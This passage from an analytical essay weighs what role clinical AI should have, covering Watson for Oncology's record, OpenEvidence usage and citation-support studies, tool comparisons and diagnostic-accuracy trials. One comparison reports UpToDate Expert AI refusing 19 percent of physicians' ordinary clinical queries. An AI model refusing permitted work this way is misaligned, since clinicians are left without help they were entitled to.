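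Staff often had to type these details in. IBM could connect the software to a hospital's electronic records, but many American oncologists avoided the expense. *Physicians’ Perceptions of and Satisfaction With Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Treatment*, an IBM-funded review by Emani, Rui and colleagues, gives times from Manipal Hospital in India. Collecting and entering the data for a cancer that had not spread took 20 minutes at first and 12 after staff had done about ten cases. Cancers that had spread took five to seven minutes longer. The software then took about 40 seconds to produce its recommendations.

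Sloan Kettering's clinicians supplied Watson for Oncology with medical literature, guidelines, patient records and doctors' notes, and taught it which treatments they would choose for which patients. The system sorted treatments into three groups. "Recommended" treatments followed Sloan Kettering's preferred approach, those "for consideration" were alternatives supported by evidence, and those "not recommended" were unsuitable for the patient.

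The "recommended" label thus combined evidence with one hospital's preference. If trials showed two courses of chemotherapy to be equally effective, and Sloan Kettering's doctors preferred the one with fewer visits, the system could label that one "recommended" and the other "for consideration". A doctor elsewhere might think the first had stronger evidence behind it. Users asked IBM to explain how the system scored and ranked its options, which suggests that the labels did not make this clear.

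Nathan Levitan, chief medical officer for IBM's oncology business, described the product more modestly, telling OncLive that it did not diagnose or replace the physician but was "information at the point of care". It did leave both the diagnosis and the final decision to doctors, but it also labelled treatments as recommended for a particular patient, so its role was advisory.

The product also supplied information by linking each option to published studies, and some users seem to have valued this more. Emani and colleagues report a survey of 51 oncologists in China who scored its uses out of ten. Medical education scored highest at 8.1, and help with the literature scored 7.7. Decision support, the product's purpose, scored 6.4, the lowest of the six uses listed. This is only one opinion survey, but the results fit the view that specialists wanted the evidence more than the recommendations.

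### Why agreement with experts proves little

Most hospitals that evaluated Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which its recommendation matched the decision of experts. The experts were usually a tumour board, a group of specialists who meet to agree on a patient's treatment. Researchers commonly counted a match if Watson had labelled the board's choice either "recommended" or "for consideration".

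Concordance between Watson for Oncology's recommendations and clinicians' treatment decisions varied widely. *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice for Patients with Cancer in China* (Zhou and colleagues, 2019) found concordance of 96 percent for ovarian cancer and 12 percent for stomach cancer. *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology* (Lee and colleagues, 2018) found about 49 percent among 656 patients with colon cancer in South Korea. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar and colleagues, 2018) reported 93 percent for 638 patients at Manipal.

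The Manipal figure was initially 73 percent. The board had made its original decisions between 2014 and 2016, and treatments had since changed, so it reconsidered the cases where it had disagreed with the software, without seeing the software's recommendations. This was reasonable, because otherwise recommending newer drugs would have lowered Watson's score. However, the board did not reconsider the cases that already matched, so the review could only raise the figure, and the entire 20-point gain came from doctors changing their minds.

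A high figure would not show that the recommendations were correct, either. Suppose that each of 100 patients has one best treatment, the board picks it for 80 of them, and Watson matches the board in 90. If the ten mismatches are all cases the board got right, Watson is correct for only 70 patients. If they are all cases the board got wrong and Watson got right, it is correct for 90. In general, if the board is correct in a share $a$ of cases and concordance is $c$, with $a + c$ at least 1, the software's own accuracy $w$ can lie anywhere in the range

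$$a + c - 1 \;\leq\; w \;\leq\; 1 - |a - c|.$$

A system that agrees with the board in 90 percent of cases could therefore be clearly worse than the board or clearly better. To tell which, someone has to determine the best treatment without relying on the board's opinion.

Doctors and software can also make the same mistake. For years, many women with early, hormone-sensitive breast cancer and a middling score on a genetic test of the tumour received chemotherapy. In 2018, a large trial called TAILORx found that most of those over 50 did just as well on hormone treatment alone. If a board and a program had both recommended chemotherapy for one of these women in 2016, a concordance study would have counted the case as a success, even though the chemotherapy would have caused side effects such as hair loss, probably without helping her.

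Mismatches are equally ambiguous. Emani and colleagues describe Chinese doctors who chose chemotherapy because their patients could not afford the drug that Watson recommended, and the software did not check whether China had approved the immunotherapy drugs it suggested. In Mexico, doctors departed from Watson's advice because of cost and because the advice didn't follow national guidelines. Some of these recommendations may have been excellent for a well-insured patient in New York but were poor advice for the patient in question, and a low concordance figure doesn't distinguish such cases from medical errors.

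Concordance also does not measure benefit to patients. When the software recommends what the doctor already planned, the patient's treatment does not change, so treatment can improve only when the recommendation differs from the doctor's plan. A product with 100 percent concordance might still reassure doctors or save them time.

### When the advice changed decisions

In a later study at Manipal, the tumour board decided on treatment for 1,000 patients with breast, lung or bowel cancer between 2016 and 2018, then reviewed Watson for Oncology's suggestions. It changed its decision in 136 cases, or 13.6 percent. In 55 percent of these, the reason was recent evidence for a newer treatment. Accounts differ slightly on a further 30 percent. OncLive attributes these changes to more personalised alternatives, while Emani and colleagues attribute them to new information about the patient's genes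 and other characteristics.

Levitan considered this among IBM's most important findings because it showed an effect on decisions. Shridar Ganesan, an oncologist at the Rutgers Cancer Institute of New Jersey, replied that it was "not clear those changes were actually for the better". His objection seems decisive on whether patients benefited, since the reported findings don't cover whether the 136 lived longer or had fewer side effects. A board that reviews 1,000 cases a second time will also change some decisions even without software, and there was no comparison group to measure how many. Still, the about 75 changes that came from newer evidence are a plausible benefit, though a good literature search might have led to them without any recommendation from the software.

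An American study examined which doctors the software could help. Three breast cancer specialists chose an option that the software classed as acceptable 87.9 percent of the time without seeing its output. Oncologists who did not usually treat breast cancer chose a "recommended" option 75.5 percent of the time on their own, and a "recommended" or "for consideration" option 95.3 percent of the time with the software. The investigators, who included IBM staff, concluded that it could help less experienced doctors make better decisions.

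Andre Goy, who directed the cancer centre involved, told OncLive that the software added little for his specialists but might improve a generalist's decisions by 25 percent, and the patient's outcome too. The figures he had do not support that. The rise from 75.5 to 95.3 percent may come partly from a change in counting, because only the second figure includes a certain category of treatments. More importantly, doctors who have just read a list of recommendations tend to choose from it whether or not it is good. The study shows that generalists followed the software, but this is an improvement only if the software's choices were better than the ones they replaced, and the specialists' 87.9 percent is only indirect evidence of that. Generalists are still the most likely to benefit, as Emani and colleagues also argue for countries with few oncologists.

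### The MD Anderson project and the unsafe recommendations

IBM's best-known failure in a hospital was a different product, the Oncology Expert Advisor, which it worked on with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The system used Watson to recommend care and match patients with clinical trials. MD Anderson tried it in leukaemia and then in lung cancer, spent $62 million, and stopped the project in 2016.

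An audit by the University of Texas System, which includes MD Anderson, found that the tool did not work with the hospital's new Epic record system. It still relied on the old one, so its drug protocols and trial data were out of date. OncLive reports that IBM acknowledged in the audit that the tool was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use" and barred its use in treating patients, except for further testing. The auditors mainly examined how the hospital had bought and paid for the project. They offered no opinion on whether the software's medical reasoning was sound, so the audit is not proof that Watson gave bad cancer advice.

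In July 2018, the health news outlet STAT reported on internal IBM slides from the previous year. According to the slides, IBM's specialists and customers had found several "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson for Oncology. In one example, the system suggested chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause serious bleeding, and its label at the time carried a prominent warning about this. Sloan Kettering said the example came from testing, not from the care of a real patient. IBM said it had improved the product in response to client feedback and new evidence.

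According to the slides, much of the trouble came from training. For each type of cancer, a few specialists had written treatment choices for invented patients, sometimes only a few hundred. Invented cases can avoid the outdated treatments found in old records and include rare combinations of problems that might not turn up in years of real patients. But an invented patient has only the problems that somebody thought to include. If nobody writes a lung cancer case with severe bleeding, the system may never learn that bleeding changes the choice of drug.

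The developers tested the system on real cases as well as invented ones. Kris, Gucalp and colleagues (2015) describe a test on recent cases in *Assessing the performance of Watson for oncology, a decision support system*, a conference abstract from Sloan Kettering. A test on ordinary cases can still easily miss a rare and dangerous combination. If one patient in 500 has such a combination, a sample of 100 cases has about an 82 percent chance of containing none.

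In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. The sale was a commercial decision and included products unrelated to cancer treatment, so it provides little evidence about what role a more accurate system should have.

### Which failures came from the role

Two of these failures would have happened even if the system had only supplied information. At MD Anderson, a plain summary of the patient's drugs would have been just as out of date, because it would have come from a record system that the hospital had stopped using. Any tool that needed to know about the patient would also have required the 20 minutes of typing. Better connections to the patient record could have fixed both problems without changing the system's role.

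The case of the bleeding patient is harder to classify. A gap in the training data caused the error, but the gap was dangerous because the system turned its data into a recommendation. If the doctor had instead read the manufacturer's label for bevacizumab, the warning would have been there. But a summary that left out the patient's bleeding could still have misled the doctor.

Watson's trouble in China and Mexico came mostly from its role of recommending treatments. A report that a drug prolonged survival in a trial is as true in Beijing as in New York, but whether to give a patient the drug also depends on what she can pay, what the regulator has approved and what she wants. Without all of that information, a system's recommendation is of little use. IBM could have added local prices and drug approvals, and two-thirds of the surveyed Chinese oncologists wanted it to add locally available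 treatments. The patient's wishes are harder to add because they often aren't recorded.

Marketing made this worse. IBM's supporters had promoted Watson as a machine that could "reason with purpose" and perhaps find new approaches to cancer. A hospital that bought it expecting this got a system whose top category reproduced another hospital's preferences. That could be quite useful in a town without a breast cancer specialist, but it was bound to disappoint the specialists in Goy's centre.

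None of these systems made clinical decisions, so their record is weak evidence about what would happen if a hospital let one do so. MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 never got far enough to be given that role, and Watson for Oncology left every prescription to a doctor. This limited the harm, because doctors could reject its recommendations. For example, the Chinese oncologists who thought a recommended drug was too expensive for their patient could prescribe something else.

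## Whether an information-only role leaves the decision with the clinician

Supporters of the narrow view want the system to make no recommendations, even ones that doctors can reject. They argue that if it supplies only facts and their sources, a clinician can check the sources and combine the facts with what only she knows, such as how ill the patient looks or which side effect he dreads. An error in the answer can then harm someone only if she misses it. If the system states twice the correct dose of an antibiotic, for example, she opens the manufacturer's instructions, sees the mistake and prescribes the right dose.

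Clinicians know things that never reach the record, so that part of the argument is sound. The rest depends on whether the sources support the answers and whether clinicians notice when they don't.

### What clinicians ask

OpenEvidence is the most widely used tool of this kind in the United States. It searches medical journals and guidelines, then uses a language model to write an answer with references. It is free to licensed clinicians because drug and device companies pay to advertise on it, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). Some hospitals, including Mount Sinai in New York, have built it into their electronic records, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026).

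On 15 October 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an analysis of OpenEvidence queries by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes the work, which covered about 271 million queries from 952,008 American clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. Over that time the number of people using the tool each month rose from 355 to 703,265. Clinicians with less than ten years in practice sent 43.4 queries a month each, compared with 29.9 for those with twenty years or more, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*

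Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026) reports that researchers used a language model to sort a sample of 38.8 million queries by purpose. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9 percent of physicians' queries. Treatment and management made up 33.1 percent of the total, and diagnosis 13.9 percent. The treatment questions were about choosing drugs, adjusting doses, checking safety and dealing with complications.

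The published categories do not separate requests for information, such as a drug's usual dose, from requests for a recommendation. Jena said earlier in 2026 that in about 60 percent of searches a physician described a patient and asked what to do. That figure exceeds the published share for all clinical decisions, so it is probably too high. But physicians sent 172.1 million of the queries, and about 57 million of those concerned treatment if the sample is representative. Even if only one in ten of these treatment queries asked for a recommendation about a particular patient, OpenEvidence would have received more than five million such requests.

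Many of the questions also fell outside the physician's own specialty. The share ranged from 35 percent for cancer and blood specialists to 88 percent for emergency physicians, who see every kind of illness. About 70 percent of surgeons' queries were not about surgery. Doctors have the most reason to look things up in an unfamiliar field, where they are also least likely to recognise a wrong answer.

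OpenEvidence supplied the de-identified data and employs three of the study's authors, but it did not fund the work. The JAMA Network also licenses its articles to the company, as the IA médicale blog notes in *OpenEvidence* (2026). These ties matter less for a count of queries than they would for a judgement of quality, which the study did not assess. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out that the study cannot establish whether the answers were right or whether care improved.

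### Whether the citations support the claims

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three ways a reference can fail: the source may not exist, it may not support the specific claim, or it may not be adequate for what the reader intends to do. The paper argues that most citation displays help readers check only whether the source exists.

In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence 150 prompts, examined all 4,979 references it returned, and confirmed none as fabricated. Retrieval seems to have largely solved the problem of invented articles for this tool, but Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the articles supported OpenEvidence's claims.

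Other researchers have tested this for general language models and found worse results. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support 50 to 90 percent of answers. With GPT-4o using web search, about 30 percent of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one. If unsupported statements were spread evenly, about 83 percent of five-statement answers would contain at least one ($1 - 0.7^5$). The observed share is much lower, which suggests that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. A doctor who spot-checks a few answers and finds them sound may therefore have missed the bad ones.

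A citation to a whole article is slow to check, so in *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) required models to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. They gave fourteen models 222 questions generated from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. A program checked that each quote came from the guidelines, and another language model judged whether it supported every detail of the claim. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 70 claims and mostly agreed with the judging model.

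The share of claims that passed both tests ranged from 13.2 percent for GPT-4.1 mini to 78.3 percent for GPT-5 mini. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, attached real quotes to 98 percent of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1 percent. In one case it wrote that a pregnant woman should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quote confirmed the drug, the dose and the purpose but did not mention 12 weeks. A doctor who relied on the quote could not tell whether the starting time came from the guideline or from the model.

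Much of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections the model had received. When Zhang and colleagues had those sections searched again, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1 percent. The 37.1 percent figure therefore mainly reflects poor quoting rather than false medical claims. It still counts against the argument from checkable sources, which requires that the clinician can check a claim from what she is shown. The test conditions were also favourable, because the guidelines contained an answer to every question.

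Cited sources rarely contradict the claims they are attached to. Zhang and colleagues found almost no contradictions, and *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports an audit of 200 citations from a system built for traceable evidence, in which 1 percent of the cited abstracts contradicted the claim. More often, the claim adds a detail or is slightly stronger than the source. In 40 of the 645 claims for which Opus 5 had a genuine quote, the model made a recommendation sound stronger than the guideline did, for example by changing "should" to "must". These faults are harder to notice than a contradiction because the source is on the right subject and mostly agrees with the claim.

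### Whether an error stops with the clinician

Checking every reference would take too long. OpenEvidence returned an average of 33 references per answer in the test by Lotan and colleagues. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* estimates that it takes two to five minutes to find a reference from its author and year and check that it supports the claim. At two minutes each, 33 references would take more than an hour. Links make the search quicker, but the clinician still has to find the relevant passage and read it.

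In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch physicians described quicker ways to check a model's answer, such as relying on their own knowledge and gut feeling, rereading the answer, or asking the model further questions. Some looked at which sources it had used and felt reassured if these were reliable. Looking at the list of sources can expose a dubious website, but it won't show whether a respectable journal article supports the claim.

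A rough model shows how much depends on the doctor's own knowledge. Let $e$ be the share of answers with a harmful error, $k$ the chance that she recognises the error unaided, $c$ the chance that she otherwise opens the sources, and $d$ the chance that they then reveal it. The share of answers whose error gets past her is

$$e\,(1-k)\,(1-cd).$$

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers contain a harmful error. In her own field, a clinician recognises 60 percent of these errors, opens the sources for a fifth of the rest, and finds the error half the time she looks. She misses 18. In an unfamiliar field, where she recognises only 20 percent, she misses 36. Even if she opened the sources every time in the unfamiliar field, she would miss 20, still more than in her own field. These numbers are invented, and trials of clinicians working with AI test this more directly. But the emergency physicians and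 surgeons in the *JAMA* study often asked about unfamiliar fields, where they had to rely on the sources most.

### Medical tools compared with general models

Medical sources could still be worth having if they improved the answers themselves. In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin published a test of this in *Nature Medicine*. They compared three general language models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. UpToDate is a long-established electronic reference for doctors, and Expert AI lets them ask it questions in conversation.

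The evaluation had three parts. The first used 500 MedQA multiple-choice questions, written in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The second used 500 tasks from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The third used 100 queries that doctors at NYU Langone had put to the hospital's own GPT system. Three physicians from a group of twelve rated each answer to these queries from 1 to 4, considering correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had produced it. The scores below come from Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article for the German outlet heise.

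| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The medical tools did about as well on the doctors' queries as the AI summary at the top of an ordinary Google search. UpToDate Expert AI refused 19 percent of these queries, while the general models refused between 1 and 3 percent. A refusal leaves the decision with the clinician more clearly than any answer could, though she may well ask another tool the same question.

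The companies objected strongly, and UpToDate complained that nobody could reproduce the results because Oermann's team had released only sample questions. Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that peer reviewers had already raised the main problem with the first two parts of the study, that general models may have seen the published questions and answers in training. Another problem was that AI models had marked those parts. The doctors' queries avoid both problems, and two outside researchers, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, found them the most convincing part of the study. But Ghassemi thought the ratings would favour the general models because they write more fluently.

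OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It claimed that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that the paper came after it refused. Oermann replied that the researchers stood by their results and had disclosed their relevant interests. Such a conflict might have affected the choice of tests, but it wouldn't easily explain the physicians' ratings, because they didn't know which system they were judging.

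A second comparison, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. In it, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, and most of the questions came from OpenEvidence users. OpenEvidence's win rate for accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. But OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2 percent of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. Patel and Jena, two of the authors, also worked on the *JAMA* study.

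The choice of questions can't fully explain the disagreement. Each team drew its main questions from users of the kind of tool that then won, but both teams also used HealthBench, and their results differed there too. The general models led by a wide margin when AI judges marked answers against set criteria, whereas OpenEvidence led by 14 points on accuracy when physicians compared answers side by side. Feng and colleagues used newer versions of two of the general models, so the general models' earlier win was not due to better models. The ranking seems to depend heavily on who grades the answers and how, so a hospital should not assume that a tool restricted to medical literature gives better or worse answers.

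In the main analysis by Feng and colleagues, physicians saw the answers without their citations, yet OpenEvidence's largest lead, 39 points, was for the quality of its sources. The physicians must have judged the sources from the text alone, perhaps from the guidelines it mentioned. The results were similar for physicians who saw the citations, so the first group's impression may have been correct, but they formed it without checking the sources.

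### How information can settle a decision

In the *Nature Medicine* evaluation, the systems' safety scores did not differ significantly, but the reviewers often noted that OpenEvidence had left out clinically important content, which was sometimes relevant to safety. Like the summary that left out a patient's recent bleed, such answers can influence a doctor's decision without recommending anything.

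Feng and colleagues reproduce two answers to a question about which blood tests patients need every year after bariatric surgery (operations on the stomach or gut for weight loss). In one answer, a comprehensive panel "should include" vitamin B12, folate, iron, vitamin D, zinc, copper and thiamine, along with some general tests. The other includes thiamine only for patients with risk factors such as vomiting or rapid weight loss, and adds vitamin A, especially after certain operations that bypass much of the gut. Neither answer is about a particular patient, so both count as information.

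Suppose a family doctor is seeing a woman who had one of those operations three years ago and feels well. The doctor will probably test for thiamine and not vitamin A if she reads the first answer, and do the reverse if she reads the second. The choice matters because a lack of vitamin A can damage the woman's sight. The first answer mentions that protocols vary with the type of operation, but only in its last lines, when the doctor may have already chosen the tests. Its wording also makes the panel sound complete, while the second answer's "if" and "especially" prompt the doctor to think about which operation the woman had. The doctor could check every citation in the first answer, find them all accurate, and still not think of vitamin A.

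Confident wording can also make weak evidence look like a reason to act. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, GPT and Gemini drafted updates to guidance on a rare lymphoma. Both models tended to describe modest effects as "practice-changing", and Gemini often presented results from early trials as standard care. A cancer specialist would probably object, but a general physician who reads that a drug is now standard has little reason to consider anything else.

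Information does not always have this effect. According to Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, a Mayo Clinic study of five patient cases found that OpenEvidence's recommendations were accurate but had a more limited effect on treatment decisions. Five cases are very few, and Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026) notes that Mayo is an investor in the company. Still, the result fits the view of Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who likes the tool. He told Spichak it would be "crazy" to follow its every recommendation for every patient. An experienced doctor who already has a plan can treat the answer as a second opinion, while a doctor without a plan may adopt it as her own.

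### Search engines and textbooks

Defenders of the information role can reply that doctors have always depended on other people's selections. A textbook's author decides which treatments to mention and in what order, and a search engine ranks articles. Human authors misuse sources too. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) cites research showing that a substantial share of scholarly citations do not faithfully represent the source. Yet people don't conclude from this that textbooks make clinical decisions. Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, likewise regards OpenEvidence and UpToDate as reference materials.

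For a simple lookup the comparison is fair. Rodman uses OpenEvidence for things like a drug dose, and it makes little difference whether he reads the number there or in a handbook. The comparison is weaker when the answer has already combined several sources and fitted them to the patient. With a textbook, the doctor of the man with atrial fibrillation, poor kidneys and a recently bleeding ulcer would read separate chapters on preventing strokes, kidney function and bleeding ulcers, and work out for herself how they apply to him. She might notice that the chapters conflict, or that the trials behind the stroke advice excluded patients who had bled recently. A language model combines the sources before she sees anything. Its answer might cite a sound source for each fact while no source supports its overall conclusion, and checking the references one by one would not reveal this.

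If the doctor forgets to mention the ulcer, a fitted answer probably won't account for it either. The textbook has a section on bleeding whether or not she asks, and she might see it while turning the pages. A fitted answer can be better than her own reading, particularly if she is tired or would have looked at the wrong row of a dosing table. But when it is better, it is because the system has done part of the clinical reasoning that the information role was supposed to leave to her.

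Textbooks are also easier to correct than a conversational system's answers. Thousands of doctors read the same page, so if it gives a wrong dose, one of them will probably notice and the publisher can fix it for everyone. Hospital pharmacists can review a protocol before anyone uses it. A conversational system writes a new answer each time, and perhaps only one doctor ever reads it. The hospital can test a sample of these answers, but it cannot approve each one in advance.

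How much of the decision stays with the doctor depends partly on the system's design. A hospital could have the system show the relevant passages side by side, with their disagreements visible, and leave the doctor to combine them. She would then do more of the reasoning herself, but lose much of the time the tool was meant to save.

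## Whether diagnostic accuracy justifies a decision-making role

When a system fits its answer to the patient, it does part of the doctor's reasoning for her. Supporters of the wide view ask why she should still have the last word if the system reasons better than she does. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The system's clinical judgements are more accurate than those of the available clinicians.
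2. Patients do better when the more accurate judge decides.
3. The system should therefore make the decision.

In 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, and Vinod and Neal Khosla argued in *JAMA* for autonomous AI. Robert Wachter, a physician who debated them, agrees that AI will eventually be able to turn a messy real case into an accurate statement of the problem, which many doctors had expected to remain a human skill. But in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he finds their conclusion too optimistic because it neglects what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. Professional bodies dispute the claim about accuracy itself. A day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions, the AMA and five specialty societies objected to descriptions of AI as smarter than physicians (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*).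 Physicians' societies have an obvious interest in the answer, so the dispute has to be settled with evidence.

### What exam scores measure

In September 2026 OpenEvidence announced that its new Darwin model had answered every question on MedQA correctly. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports this as the first perfect result on the test. The score is the company's own claim, and the NYU researchers had measured 89.6 percent for an earlier version of the tool.

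A model that scores near 100 percent has far fewer gaps in its textbook knowledge than Watson's medical version, which got 42 percent of its examination questions right. If a model makes no mistakes on $n$ questions, we can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate on similar questions is below $3/n$. The standard MedQA test has 1,273 questions, so a perfect score would put the limit at about one error in 420, which few doctors could match.

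That calculation assumes that the model hadn't seen the published questions in training. If the answer key contains mistakes, a model with a perfect score reproduced them too. The calculation also covers only questions of the same kind. An exam question might describe a man with tearing chest pain that spreads to his back and a different blood pressure in each arm. These findings point to aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. The question writer has already gathered the findings, and the right answer is among the options. A real patient may say only that his chest hurts, and someone has to think of measuring the pressure in both arms.

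This preparation made a large difference in one experiment. According to Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, three language models identified the relevant condition in 94.9 percent of scenarios when given the written case, but in less than 34.5 percent when 1,298 members of the public described the scenarios in conversation. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and a nurse would describe a case better than most of the participants did. But the models had the same medical knowledge in both parts of the experiment, so a hospital can't use an exam score to predict how well a system will do with the information its own staff enter.

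### The Science study

The best-known evidence that a language model can diagnose better than physicians is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 30 April 2026). The researchers, mainly at Harvard Medical School, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and Stanford, tested OpenAI's o1 series, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Five experiments tested o1-preview, an early version, on published cases and vignettes, and the sixth tested the full o1 on records of emergency patients.

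The published cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* series that Miller's team had used to test INTERNIST-1. On 143 of them, o1-preview listed the right diagnosis 78.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 70.7 to 84.8) and ranked it first 52 percent of the time (44 to 61). Two physicians also rated its choice of the next test to order, judging it exactly right in 87.5 percent of 136 cases and unhelpful in 1.5 percent.

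The model might have memorised some of these cases in training. To check, Brodeur and colleagues compared cases from before and after the end of its training data. Its accuracy was 79.8 percent on the earlier cases and 73.5 percent on the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The percentages imply that the later group had only 34 cases, so the comparison could have missed a modest memorisation effect.

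In three experiments with vignettes, physicians in earlier studies had already answered the same cases:

| Task | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up the reasoning (perfect scores) | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 |
| Diagnosis, six cases (median score) | 97% | 92% | 74% |
| Management, five cases (median score) | 89% | 42% | 34% |

The six diagnostic cases come from the 1994 test of DXplain, QMR and two similar programs and have never been released publicly, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. But with so few cases, its 20-point lead over physicians could be due to chance (the interval runs from −0.4 to 40.9).

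The model's lead in management was 48 points (38 to 59), which is very unlikely to be due to chance. This result matters more for the argument because management covers what to do for the patient. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a published letter about the study, objects that the gap cannot be clearly attributed to the model's superiority. A marking scheme that gives points for each appropriate step may favour long answers, which a model can write more easily than a doctor with limited time.

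In the remaining vignette experiment, the model estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. It did about as well as GPT-4, and its estimates varied far less than those of 553 practitioners.

### The 76 emergency patients

The emergency experiment is the most relevant to hospitals because it used real patients rather than cases written for teaching. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes a random sample of patients who came to Beth Israel's emergency department within a two-week period and were then admitted to a general ward or intensive care. The published analysis covers 76 of them.

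The team extracted the text in each patient's record at three time points. At triage, this was mostly the nurse's note, the main complaint and the first vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure. The second set added the emergency physician's notes, blood tests and imaging reports, and the third came from the admission notes. The o1 model, GPT-4o and two experienced internists (specialists in general adult medicine) each received this text and listed up to five possible diagnoses.

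Two other internists, both members of the research team, read each patient's whole record, including later visits, and agreed on the true diagnosis. They then graded every list from 0 to 5 without knowing who had produced it. To hide the source, the team used another language model to put all the lists into the same format. The percentages below are the share of lists that scored 4 or 5, meaning they contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

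| Time point | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 correctly diagnosed 9 more patients than one physician and 13 more than the other. The differences were statistically significant at triage and after the emergency physician's evaluation, but not at admission. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the accuracy percentages. With 76 patients, the usual formula gives each percentage a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

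The blinding mostly worked. One grader answered "can't tell" for 94.4 percent of the lists and the other for 83.6 percent. But the second grader correctly identified the source of 15.2 percent, so nearly all his guesses seem to have been right. Any bias he had for or against the model's lists could have affected about one grade in six, although the two graders discussed their disagreements before settling on a score.

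### Objections to the emergency result

The physicians in the comparison were internists, according to the paper itself. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, Panthagani (2026), who is training in emergency medicine, objects that emergency physicians have far more practice at working from a few lines of information. Panthagani also points out that the model's lead disappeared at admission, when internists normally take over. Headlines that called the physicians ER doctors, such as KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*, were wrong, and NPR, the source of the KIOS story, later corrected its own headline.

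The objection is fair, but the table doesn't fully support Panthagani's explanation. At admission, one internist was still 12 points behind the model, about as far as the better internist had been at triage. A sample of 76 is too small to establish whether the internists caught up because they were doing more familiar work or because the diagnosis had become easier for everyone.

Panthagani's other main objection is that an emergency physician's first task is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill him. If she can list only five possible diagnoses for chest pain, she will include a heart attack and leave out heartburn, even if heartburn is more likely. Suppose that 90 of 100 patients with chest pain have something harmless and 10 have something deadly. A system that correctly diagnoses 88 of the harmless cases and 5 of the deadly ones is 93 percent accurate. A doctor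 who correctly diagnoses 70 of the harmless cases and all 10 deadly ones is 80 percent accurate, but patients would be much safer with her.

Brodeur and colleagues partly concede this. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and write that emergency decisions often concern how urgent the case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. In 18 of their vignettes, given only the triage information, o1-preview listed a median of 92 percent of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, not significantly more than physicians or GPT-4. So its advantage in naming diseases did not clearly extend to the dangerous ones, though there is no sign that it did worse than the physicians.

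The emergency result is harder to apply to triage because the hospital had admitted all 76 patients. A triage system also has to recognise people who can be sent home. If it suspected a heart attack in every patient with heartburn, it would fill the hospital with people who don't need to be there. The experiment could not measure such false alarms because its sample left out everyone the emergency department sent home.

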